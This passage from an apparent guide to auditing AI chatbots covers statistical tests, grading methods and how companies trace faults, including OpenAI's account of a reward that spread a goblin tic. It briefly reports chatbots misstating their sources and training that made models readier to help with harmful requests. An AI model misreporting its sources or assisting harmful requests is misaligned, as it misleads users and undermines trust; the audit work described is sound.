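The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A gap in any of the 20 groups then counts only if it is significant at 0.05/20, or 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. This makes real gaps harder to detect, so the audit needs more answers. In the formula for sample size, 1.96 becomes 3.02, which raises the number of answers per group from 683 to about 1,300.

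Two other corrections miss fewer real differences. For both, the auditor sorts the *p-values*, each of which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups don't really differ. Suppose the six smallest are 0.001, 0.0024, 0.0027, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05.

- *Holm's method* compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The third value, 0.0027, passes because its limit is 0.05/18, or 0.0028. The fourth fails. Holm's method therefore finds three gaps where Bonferroni finds two, with the same protection against false alarms.
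- The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* compares the $k$-th smallest value with $k \times 0.05/20$, finds the last one that passes and accepts everything up to it. The fifth value, 0.012, is below 0.0125, so it finds five gaps. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps to 5%, and does not limit the chance of having any.

An auditor about to accuse a company in public should probably use Holm's method. A company that is looking for groups to investigate further can use Benjamini–Hochberg, because it will catch most of the mistakes in the follow-up. Either way, the correction has to include every comparison the auditor made, including those with uninteresting results. *evalci* does this by running all the pairwise comparisons itself, which for six chatbots means 15.

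### Stopping early without cheating

All these calculations fix the number of questions in advance. But if Spanish-speaking customers are losing refunds, the auditor will want to stop as soon as the evidence is clear, even if that is before the two-hundredth pair. Checking the p-value periodically and stopping when it drops below 5% makes false alarms more likely. With five equally spaced checks, the chance of one is about 14%, and if the auditor never stops checking, a false alarm is certain eventually.

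Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this problem by treating the audit as a gambling game. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each result before seeing it. If the service treats the groups equally, nobody can expect to profit, so growing wealth is evidence of unequal treatment.

For the paired refund claims, let $d$ be 1 if only the English version gets a refund, −1 if only the Spanish version does, and 0 if both get the same result. After each pair, the auditor's wealth changes to

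$$\text{new wealth} = \text{old wealth} \times (1 + \lambda d)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each pair that favours English multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each pair that favours Spanish halves it. If the two are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1. By a result called *Ville's inequality*, the chance that wealth in a fair game ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. So the auditor can check after every pair and stop as soon as it gets there, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

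In the earlier example, 30 of 200 pairs disagreed and split 24 to 6. If the disagreements arrived at a steady four to one, wealth would be about 16 after the fifteenth and 24 after the next one in favour of English, so the auditor could stop after roughly 107 pairs. If the 30 disagreements split evenly, wealth would shrink to about 0.01.

The auditor can change the size and direction of the bet before each new result. Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that sets each bet using the earlier results. They compared it with repeating a standard test after every batch, on models trained on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the standard test was sometimes faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. When corrected by halving the significance level for each new batch, it was usually slower than betting.

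The method extends to several problems that auditors meet in practice:

- If only gaps above 3 percentage points matter, the auditor subtracts 0.03 from the difference before each bet. The test then takes longer, because only the part of the gap above 3 points makes money.
- If a company collected its records for another purpose, the auditor can weight each one by its share of real use divided by its chance of selection. This fails for customers whom the company had no chance of selecting.
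- If a fair service becomes unfair, the same bets can detect the change. A gap that opens for a few days and closes again may escape.

Repeats of a question still aren't independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models can read stock charts, deals with this by betting on the average score of each independent block of answers. An auditor who asks each question five times should likewise place one bet per question. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the size of the gap, since the auditor is most likely to stop just after a run of answers that happens to show a large one. If the size of the gap matters more than whether it exists, it's better to keep going until a planned number of questions has been asked.

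An auditor who follows 20 groups can run a separate bet for each. With a Bonferroni correction, one group's wealth must reach 400 to count as a detection. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) contrasts this with merging the tests, for instance by averaging the wealth across groups and stopping when the average reaches 20. If four groups each have a wealth of 100 and the others have zero, the average is 20, though no group is near 400. The auditor then knows that something is wrong but not yet which groups are affected.

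### Letting the answers choose the next question

People looking for faults rarely follow a fixed list of questions. If the chatbot gets a question about subletting wrong, they naturally ask more about subletting. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that people who build AI products often test 10 to 50 cases chosen in this way. Such cases, like complaints, can't give an average error rate.

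Auditors can instead test the claim that answers to every sufficiently common kind of question meet a minimum standard. Suppose the standard is 83% right answers, and the auditor bets that only 63% of answers about subletting are right. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.37/0.17, or 2.2, and each right one by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76. If 9 of the first 20 answers are wrong, the wealth reaches about 53, above the threshold of 20 for rejecting the claim. The auditor can switch topics at any point, because no bet is profitable on average if every topic meets the standard.

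Zhou and colleagues applied this to an AI system that extracts details such as housing problems from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. A program that used the results so far to choose each new case soon concentrated on the categories with low agreement, even though it wasn't given the cases' categories. In some tests, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

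Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. When the researchers simulated a model that was weak in chemistry, audits that followed a fixed plan often missed the weakness and passed the model. The researchers also proved that no valid method can reliably declare a pass before the auditor has spent the planned budget of questions. A company that advertises a pass should say how the auditor searched and for how long.

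### How BAFA saves queries

Adaptive selection can also help an auditor estimate the size of a gap, if a second model fills in the answers to questions the auditor doesn't ask. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, January 2026) presents such a method, called Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA).

Their first test was on a model that scores online comments for toxicity. They measured how well it ranks comments by the *AUC*, the chance that it gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If the AUC were 0.90 for comments about white people and 0.76 for comments about Black people, the gap would be 0.14. BAFA estimates this gap as follows:

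1. The auditor assembles a large pool of comments. People have already labelled each one as toxic or harmless and recorded which group it concerns.
2. The auditor sends a small starting set, balanced across groups and labels, to the system and records its scores.
3. BAFA trains two small language models to imitate those scores closely. Within that limit, it pushes one towards the largest possible gap across the whole pool and the other towards the smallest.
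4. The two gaps form an interval, say from 0.05 to 0.25. If half its width is within the chosen tolerance, the audit stops and reports the midpoint.
5. Otherwise, BAFA looks for comments that the two imitators score most differently, with an adjustment to keep the groups and labels in proportion. The system's real scores for these comments should rule out one imitator or the other.
6. The auditor sends the next batch, typically 16 comments, and goes back to step 3.

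BAFA needed 144 queries on average to bring its mean error below 0.02, while ordinary stratified sampling needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. The stratified sampling figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652, but even the lower end is almost nine times BAFA's average.

Most of the reduction in queries comes from the imitators. When the researchers kept the imitators but chose comments by stratified sampling, they needed 457 queries. The imitators therefore cut the number of queries 13-fold, and the choice of comments cut it a further threefold.

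The conditions were also favourable. The researchers had created the gap of 0.14 themselves by training the toxicity model on deliberately altered labels. The imitators were closely related to that model, and the pool held about 50,000 labelled comments. In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's occupations from short biographies, with a natural gap between men and women of about 0.02 to 0.045. BAFA needed 340 queries, about a fifth of the 1,748 that stratified sampling needed. For the first 100 queries or so, BAFA did worse than the simpler methods.

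A bigger problem in the second test was BAFA's interval, which contained the true gap only 33% to 37% of the time. It usually missed by only about 0.01, but that is large relative to a gap of 0.02. The researchers counted the queries needed to make the error small, which they could do because they had already scored the whole pool. A real auditor would have to rely on the interval to decide when to stop, and would often stop with false confidence.

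BAFA reduces the number of queries but not the number of labels, because people must label the whole pool first. It also needs a numerical score for every input, which a chatbot advising a tenant doesn't provide, so for now it suits moderation filters and screening tools better than conversations. An outside auditor with a strict query limit and a good set of labelled examples could avoid many queries by using it, but should check the result against a few hundred randomly chosen cases.

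### Asking the same questions every day

An audit done in one afternoon can't show whether a fault will persist. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is the first report from the charity's benchmark, which tests chatbots on the same questions every day. Over ten weeks, the charity's fact checkers and data scientists collected answers from five chatbots, which TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They graded repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, meaning materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

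Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the sensitive questions. But some presented outdated figures as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. The second kind of error is systematic, so repeating the same question wouldn't remove it.

Changes from day to day are harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot has a constant 80% chance of answering a question correctly. The chance that it is wrong one day and right the next is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Over 70 days, this would happen about 11 times even though the service had not changed.

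Asking the same question five times a day helps distinguish a change in the service from random variation. If all five answers are wrong on Sunday and all five are right on Monday, chance is a poor explanation, because a service that is right 80% of the time gives five wrong answers in a row only about once in 3,000 tries. If each day has both right and wrong answers, the service is probably just inconsistent. Each repeat should be in a new chat, and all of them should use either the app or the API, since answers vary more in an app.

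An auditor who gets one answer to each question a day can count the wrong answers across all the questions. Suppose each of 22 questions has a 20% chance of a wrong answer, so that four or five are wrong on a typical day. Over 70 days, there is about an 11% chance of at least one day with 11 or more wrong answers. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the ten weeks below 5%, the auditor should react only to days with 12 or more.

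A smaller but lasting change is easier to detect by comparing weeks. Suppose the company announces an update halfway through, and the auditor compares each question's error rate before and after. If 15 questions get worse, 3 get better and 4 stay the same, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. The auditor has to use the announced date, because searching the chart for the biggest jump and then testing that date amounts to making dozens of comparisons and reporting only one.

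Even a real change in the results may not come from the service. The government may have raised a benefit, making the old answer wrong, or a news site may have corrected a page that the chatbot relies on. Full Fact's criterion of *timeliness* covers the first case, but graders must update their own answers whenever the facts change. A few control questions whose answers never change, such as the year a law passed, help separate the causes. If errors rise on these too, the service has probably changed, although showing that the company swapped the model takes a different kind of test.

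## Judging the answers

An auditor who has collected 2,000 answers still has to decide which ones are wrong. If the graders miss half the errors and never mark a correct answer as wrong, the measured error rate will be half the true rate, however well the auditor chose the questions.

### Writing the answer key

An *answer key* records what counts as a right answer to each question. The auditor should write it before reading any answers, because a fluent wrong answer can be persuasive. The entry for the tenant who has moved to a new state might look like this:

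| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How long does my landlord have to return my deposit? |
| Place | Her new state |
| Right answer | 21 days |
| Last checked | October 1, 2026 |
| Source | The relevant section of the state's law |
| Must also mention | When the 21 days begin |
| Likely wrong answer | 30 days, the limit in her old state |

Graders need to know when an answer was given, because a right answer can become wrong when the facts change. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, recorded the date of every answer in its study of AI assistants and news, and told graders to use the facts as of that date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, which would have been right two months earlier, but he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

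A fact can also be right for one place and wrong for another. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the EBU and the BBC published with the study, includes an example in which ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", when that was the figure for the UK alone. A grader whose answer key listed only "seven cases" would have marked the answer correct.

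Using two independent sources for each entry in the answer key is safer than using one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily test on BBC news in which each right answer came from one BBC article. The chatbots scored 79% on questions in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. On Hindi questions they often relied on English pages that gave different details, so some of the "wrong" answers may have matched another report of the same event.

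The answer key also has to cover questions that contain a mistake. In the same study, chatbots answered 88% to 96% of well-formed questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% when the researchers added a subtle false premise. An auditor has to decide in advance whether a good answer must correct the premise or merely avoid repeating it.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but they inflate the service's scores. In a check on one day's questions, Suzgun and colleagues found that the best chatbots scored 11% to 13% lower when they had to answer in their own words.

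### Grading each fault separately

The toolkit distinguishes 38 kinds of failure. Few audits need that many, but a single grade for "bad answer" hides too much. Five faults are worth grading separately:

| Fault | Example of an answer to the tenant |
|---|---|
| Wrong | "45 days", which was never the limit |
| Outdated | "14 days", the limit before the law changed |
| Incomplete | "21 days", without saying when they begin |
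| Badly sourced | "21 days", with a link to another state's law |
| Harmful | "Just stop paying rent until you've recovered the deposit" |

One answer can have several of these faults. Harm needs its own grade because it doesn't depend on how far off the answer is. Telling the tenant "20 days" is wrong but will hardly hurt her. An answer that gives the correct deadline could still include advice that leads to her eviction. In the audit of chatbots before the US midterms, answers with a wrong or outdated fact were more than twice as common as answers that could have misled a voter.

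For each fault, the EBU's graders chose between "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. "Don't know" answers show where the instructions or the key need work. When judging whether Gemini's answers separated opinion from fact, graders chose "don't know" 44 times and found a significant problem 41 times.

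### Blind grading and agreement beyond chance

Graders who know which company's answer they are reading may judge it by the company's reputation. In *blind grading*, the auditor removes the name and anything else that could reveal it. The EBU anonymised the assistants, but one broadcaster said Gemini stood out because it kept changing how it presented sources, so some graders may have recognised it. Putting all answers into the same format helps. An auditor can't hide whether an answer is in English or Spanish, but bilingual graders can at least grade both in random order.

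Two people should grade each answer without consulting each other. Suppose they grade 200 answers about deposits:

| | Grader B: right | Grader B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: right | 160 | 12 |
| Grader A: wrong | 12 | 16 |

They agree on 176 answers, or 88%, which sounds good. But each grader marked 14% of the answers wrong, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

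$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.88 - 0.76}{1 - 0.76} = 0.5$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The graders' kappa here is halfway between the two, and they disagreed on the answers that matter most. Of the 40 answers that at least one grader marked wrong, they agreed on only 16.

A third person can settle the 24 disagreements. If many of them have the same cause, such as whether "about three weeks" counts as 21 days, the auditor should clarify the instructions and have the affected answers graded again. The auditor should publish the kappa calculated before any discussion. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the grades are right, since two graders using the same faulty answer key will make the same mistakes.

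### The broadcasters' study of AI and news

The EBU and the BBC published their study in October 2025. Between May 24 and June 10 of that year, twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to extra local questions.

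Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind. Sources were the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers. The shares of answers with significant problems show why separate grades are useful:

| Assistant | Any fault | Sources | Facts, apart from quotations | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
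| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall results but the lowest rate of significant factual errors, so the overall results alone would probably mislead a reader about its factual accuracy.

The way the broadcasters asked the questions may have made Gemini's sourcing look worse. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check, often by crediting the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU acknowledges that the request may have caused this. But the test was easier than everyday use in one respect, because many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the study.

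The grading is harder to defend. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. Each broadcaster graded about 120 answers, so if the true rate were 45% everywhere, nearly all the shares should have fallen between 36% and 54%. Either the assistants were much worse in some languages or some journalists were much stricter. The EBU says that differences in interpretation probably contributed, but its account of the method includes no kappa or similar measure of agreement between graders. Four of the broadcasters worked in English and could have graded a sample of one another's answers to show how much strictness varied.

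Local project teams checked every significant problem the journalists reported. This removes false alarms but does little to find errors the journalists missed. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because AI assistants use their reporting and may draw away their audience. The foreword calls for publishers to have more control over their content. Readers can judge individual verdicts from the published examples, and many of these verdicts, such as the one about the wrong pope, are hard to dispute.

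The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier. Its journalists found a significant problem in 51% of the 362 answers they graded in that study and 37% of the 237 they graded in the later one. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, is within the margin of error of about 7 points. The two studies also used different questions, and the first used paid versions of some assistants.

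In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The October 2025 figures were still in use when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported on an EBU event that July. Those figures describe products from mid-2025, when free users of ChatGPT got GPT-4o. The BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues is more recent and also tracked how often the chatbots cited sources and which ones. But its questions and measures differ from the EBU's, so comparing the two can't show whether sourcing has improved.

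### What can go wrong with an AI grader

Few auditors have 271 journalists to grade answers. An *AI grader*, a language model that scores another system's answers, can grade 100,000 answers in the time a person needs for a few dozen, but it also makes mistakes. Without an answer key, it may rely on outdated training data and accept Francis as the current pope. AI graders can also favour longer answers or, when comparing two, whichever comes first. The auditor can detect this order effect by swapping the answers and grading them again.

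A grader might also favour models from its own company. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that recommend products, used a grader from the same company as one of the four systems it tested. On Amazon products, the grader was slightly stricter with its own company's system, but the comparison used only 14 items, too few to show whether the grader was biased. A simpler approach is to use a grader from a company that isn't in the test, or graders from several companies.

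Simple programs sometimes grade answers better than an AI does. On businesses listed by Yelp, a rule that compared the words in two names had a smaller net error than the AI grader. An auditor who only needs to know whether an answer contains "21 days" should probably try a word search first.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to an AI grader's quality. If a service answers 90% of questions correctly, a grader that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns about such graders. The auditor therefore needs to know both the share of errors that the grader catches and the share of correct answers that it accepts. Statisticians call these *sensitivity* and *specificity*, though many papers on AI graders swap the terms because they treat a correct answer as the positive result.

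To measure both, people grade a random sample of the answers the AI graded. They shouldn't see the AI's verdict first, because it can bias them towards agreeing with it. In the audit of recommenders, they did see it first. The sample should also include borderline cases, because an auditor who picks only blatant errors will overestimate how many errors the AI catches.

### Correcting the error rate

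Suppose an AI grader marks 14% of a chatbot's answers wrong. Checks against human grades show that it catches 90% of errors and clears 95% of correct answers. If $e$ is the true error rate, $s$ the share of errors caught and $c$ the share of correct answers cleared, the grader marks a share

$$p = s\,e + (1 - c)(1 - e)$$

of all answers wrong. Solving for $e$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI graders:

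$$e = \frac{p - (1 - c)}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.14 - 0.05}{0.85} = 10.6\%$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 106 are wrong, and the grader marks 95 of them as wrong. It also marks 45 of the 894 correct answers as wrong, for a total of 140. Because most answers are correct, even a low rate of false alarms adds many answers to that total.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticizes studies with AI graders for typically giving no margin of error. Suppose the AI graded 2,000 answers, and people checked its grades on 100 wrong answers and 200 correct ones. The uncorrected 14% seems to have a margin of error of only 1.5 percentage points, but the margin for the corrected 10.6% is 3.7 points because the grader's error rates are estimates too.

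Having the AI grade a million answers would reduce the margin only to 3.3 points, while having people check 1,000 correct answers instead of 200 would reduce it to 2.4 points.

The correction fails when the grader can barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If it catches 60% of errors and clears 60% of correct answers, the correction divides by 0.2, so an error of 1 point in the observed rate becomes 5 points in the corrected one. Having too few human labels can be just as bad. The audit of recommenders had only three labelled examples of films that weren't in the MovieLens catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for MovieLens came out below zero.

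*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares this correction with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human grades. Suppose people find errors in 11% of 300 randomly chosen answers. The AI grader marks 15% of those 300 answers as wrong but 14% of the full 2,000, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average. In its simplest form, PPI++ subtracts this one-point difference from the 11%, giving 10%. If the AI grader is unreliable, PPI++ gives its verdicts less weight, so the result stays close to the human estimate.

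Both methods treat the human grades as correct. That would be a risky assumption if the human graders' kappa were 0.5, so the auditor should settle their disagreements before using the grades to check an AI.

### A grader that creates bias

A grader does the most harm to a bias audit when it makes more mistakes with one group's answers than with another's. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of deadlines wrong in both English and Spanish. The grader catches 90% of the errors in each language, but wrongly flags 5% of correct English answers and 10% of correct Spanish ones. The audit would then report an error rate of 13.5% in English and 18% in Spanish.

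| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 9% of answers | 9% of answers |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 4.5% | 9% |
| Apparent error rate | 13.5% | 18% |

The apparent gap between the languages is 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the 3 points in the claim about Spanish-speaking tenants. The auditor would therefore accuse the company of a fault that exists only in the grader. A larger sample would make the false result look more certain.

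Correcting both error rates with the grader's average performance widens the gap between them. On average, the grader marks 92.5% of correct answers as correct, and with that figure the formula gives error rates of 7.3% for English and 12.7% for Spanish, a gap of 5.5 points. The auditor has to measure the grader's accuracy separately in each language. With the right figure for each, both error rates come out at 10%.

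The same problem arises in comparisons between companies if one chatbot's style is harder to grade. An auditor who checks the grader on one chatbot and applies the result to another assumes that the grader errs equally often on both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written and human reviews of scientific papers, makes a similar assumption. It used an AI classifier to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. In testing, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, but none of these pairs came from two human reviewers. The researchers still used the figures to correct results for such pairs, and called the assumption plausible but untested.

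### Comparing two parts of one service

Some questions have no single right answer, or need an expert the auditor can't afford. If a service answers the same question in two places, the auditor can check whether the answers agree. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of answer for questions about pregnancy and baby care. An AI Overview is a summary that a language model writes from several web pages, while a Featured Snippet is a passage taken from a web page. Google sometimes shows both on the same results page.

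The researchers took most of their 1,508 questions from real Bing searches and ran them through Google in April 2025, from a New York internet address and without logging in. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions and Featured Snippets for about a third. Both appeared for 322 questions and contradicted each other in 32.3% of those.

That doesn't mean a third of the answers were wrong. Only 1.8% of the pairs, about six, were direct opposites, where at least one answer must be wrong. One such pair gave conflicting advice on whether to eat feta cheese during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, which can cause a miscarriage. In 18.7% of the pairs the numbers didn't match, but both answers could still be reasonable, as with two different age ranges for a baby's first steps. In the other 11.8%, the answers differed in some other way, such as how serious they made a risk sound.

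Hu and colleagues used human graders, partly because an earlier study of AI search had found a correlation of only 0.62 between human and AI grades. They measured agreement between graders with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which resembles kappa but works for any number of graders. Alpha was 0.74 for contradictions, with three graders, and 0.98 for whether an answer was relevant.

Graders can also check for features that a good answer might need, such as advice to consult a health professional. Only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of Featured Snippets included this advice. The researchers call this concerning but acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need it. A parent who asks when babies start to crawl, for example, probably doesn't need to be told to see a doctor.

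Another check is to ask the same question with a different slant. The researchers compared versions such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" All three versions produced an AI Overview for 118 questions. The tone of the answers didn't depend significantly on the tone of the question (p = 0.08), though a modest effect could be missed in a sample of this size.

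The researchers also found 157 AI Overviews hidden from users in the code of the results page. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. When a Featured Snippet also appeared, only 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Google had apparently hidden many of its worse answers, which suggests that consistency is a useful sign of quality.

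Consistency checks can also save expert time. A midwife could review the 104 contradictory pairs first and decide which answers were wrong. She should also check a random sample of the 218 consistent pairs, because both answers in a pair may contain the same mistake.

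## How a company traces a fault to its cause

An audit can show that a chatbot gives Spanish-speaking tenants wrong deadlines more often than other tenants, but the company can't repair the fault until it knows which part of the service causes it. Outsiders mostly see only the answers, while the company can also examine its logs, its record of changes and the model's training, and can run the service with any part switched off.

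### From a wrong answer to a repair

Suppose the share of wrong deadlines rises from 5% in September to 8% in October. The company's engineers might proceed like this:

1. Reproduce the fault. They take a conversation that went wrong, restore the same model version, system prompt, memory and search results, and run it 50 times. One wrong answer in 50 and 40 in 50 call for different searches.
2. Measure its rate. They grade a random sample of recent answers and confirm the 8%, which gives them a figure to compare later results with.
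3. Split the rate by model version, setting, language and route. English answers are still wrong 5% of the time, but Spanish ones, a fifth of the total, have gone from 5% to 20%. The same Spanish questions sent through the API still get 5%.
4. Compare the timing with the record of changes. Spanish errors jumped on October 6. That day the company added a line to the system prompt and a program that translates Spanish questions before the web search.
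5. Switch layers off one at a time. Engineers call this an *ablation*. Without the new line, the Spanish error rate stays at 20%. Without the translation program, it falls to 5%.
6. Examine the training. Here the engineers can skip this, because the fault lies outside the model. Otherwise they would look at what the training rewarded and which examples it used.
7. Predict what a repair will do, and test the prediction. The translation program turns out to drop the name of the state. The engineers predict that restoring it will bring Spanish back to 5% and leave English unchanged, and they check this on new questions.

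Steps 3 and 4 show only what the fault is associated with. Both changes made on October 6 fit the timing equally well, and only the ablation distinguishes between them. The ablation comes much closer to showing cause because the engineers change one thing themselves and keep the rest fixed.

The company also needs to know why its tests missed the fault. Perhaps every test question before the release was in English. If the company repairs the translation program but keeps the same tests, they will miss the next fault in Spanish too.

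### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that went through most of these steps. ChatGPT had developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. The fault was trivial, but OpenAI took months to find the cause, and a harmful habit could spread in the same way.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, OpenAI didn't find these increases especially alarming.

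With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and OpenAI found that they clustered in one setting. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the system prompt for "Nerdy" called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. The other settings together accounted for 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so the number of mentions per response was higher under Nerdy by a factor of

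$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

If ChatGPT had just picked up a trend from the internet, its mentions of goblins should have been spread more evenly across personality settings. But the uneven spread is only an association, because users choose their own setting. People who pick Nerdy may play more fantasy games and ask about goblins themselves. Sending identical questions with and without the Nerdy prompt would rule that out.

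OpenAI suspected that training was the cause because the habit had grown from one model to the next. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers to a task, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 of 21 only about 3% of the time.

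This comparison is better evidence of cause than the split by personality, because it holds the task fixed and reward scores directly shape what a model learns. But it doesn't show that the reward favoured the word itself, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. An engineer could settle this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in 500 answers, scoring both versions with the reward signal, and checking whether the scores fell.

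The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't immediately explain why goblins appeared elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of goblins throughout training, with and without the prompt. Both rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions became ten times as common with the prompt, they became almost ten times as common without it, from a much lower starting point.

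OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general style. That is the most likely explanation, but something else in the same training could have raised both rates. The most direct test would be to train the model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare how often each version mentions goblins. OpenAI doesn't report doing this, and it would be very expensive for a large model.

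OpenAI also found a way the habit could reinforce itself. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns from example answers, some of which come from earlier models. If a few examples mention goblins, the new model learns to mention them more often, and its answers may end up in the next set of examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

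### The repair came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Based on the earlier figures, total mentions should have fallen by roughly 66% if Nerdy's users moved to other settings and saw goblins mentioned there at the usual rate. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking did drop, which OpenAI attributes to the retirement. But retiring a personality removes only a system prompt, so the drop is weak evidence about the reward's effect.

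OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, but mentions of goblins and gremlins increased again. The Nerdy prompt therefore can't have been the whole cause, and the habit must have been in the model itself. To test whether the rewards and data caused it, OpenAI would need a model trained entirely after the repair, which it did not yet have when it published its account that April.

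Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that OpenAI added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so any user could compare the model's behavior with and without it.

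A company would find it harder to trace a bias this way, because it could seldom search for a single word. Suppose a reward favoured answers that assume every tenant has a lawyer. A person or an AI grader would first have to label thousands of training answers for that assumption, and mistakes in the labels would make the pattern harder to see.

### Predicting the side effects of retraining

Removing a reward or retraining a model can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models and found that the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the one being strengthened. Some side effects were unwelcome. For instance, models trained on examples of cooperation became more willing to help with harmful requests.

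Experiments predicted these side effects better than reasoning about them did. For models trained on examples, forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of at most about 0.35 with the observed effects. The effects of giving other models the same training had a correlation of 0.71, and the effects of simply instructing the model in a system prompt to show the trait had a correlation of 0.58.

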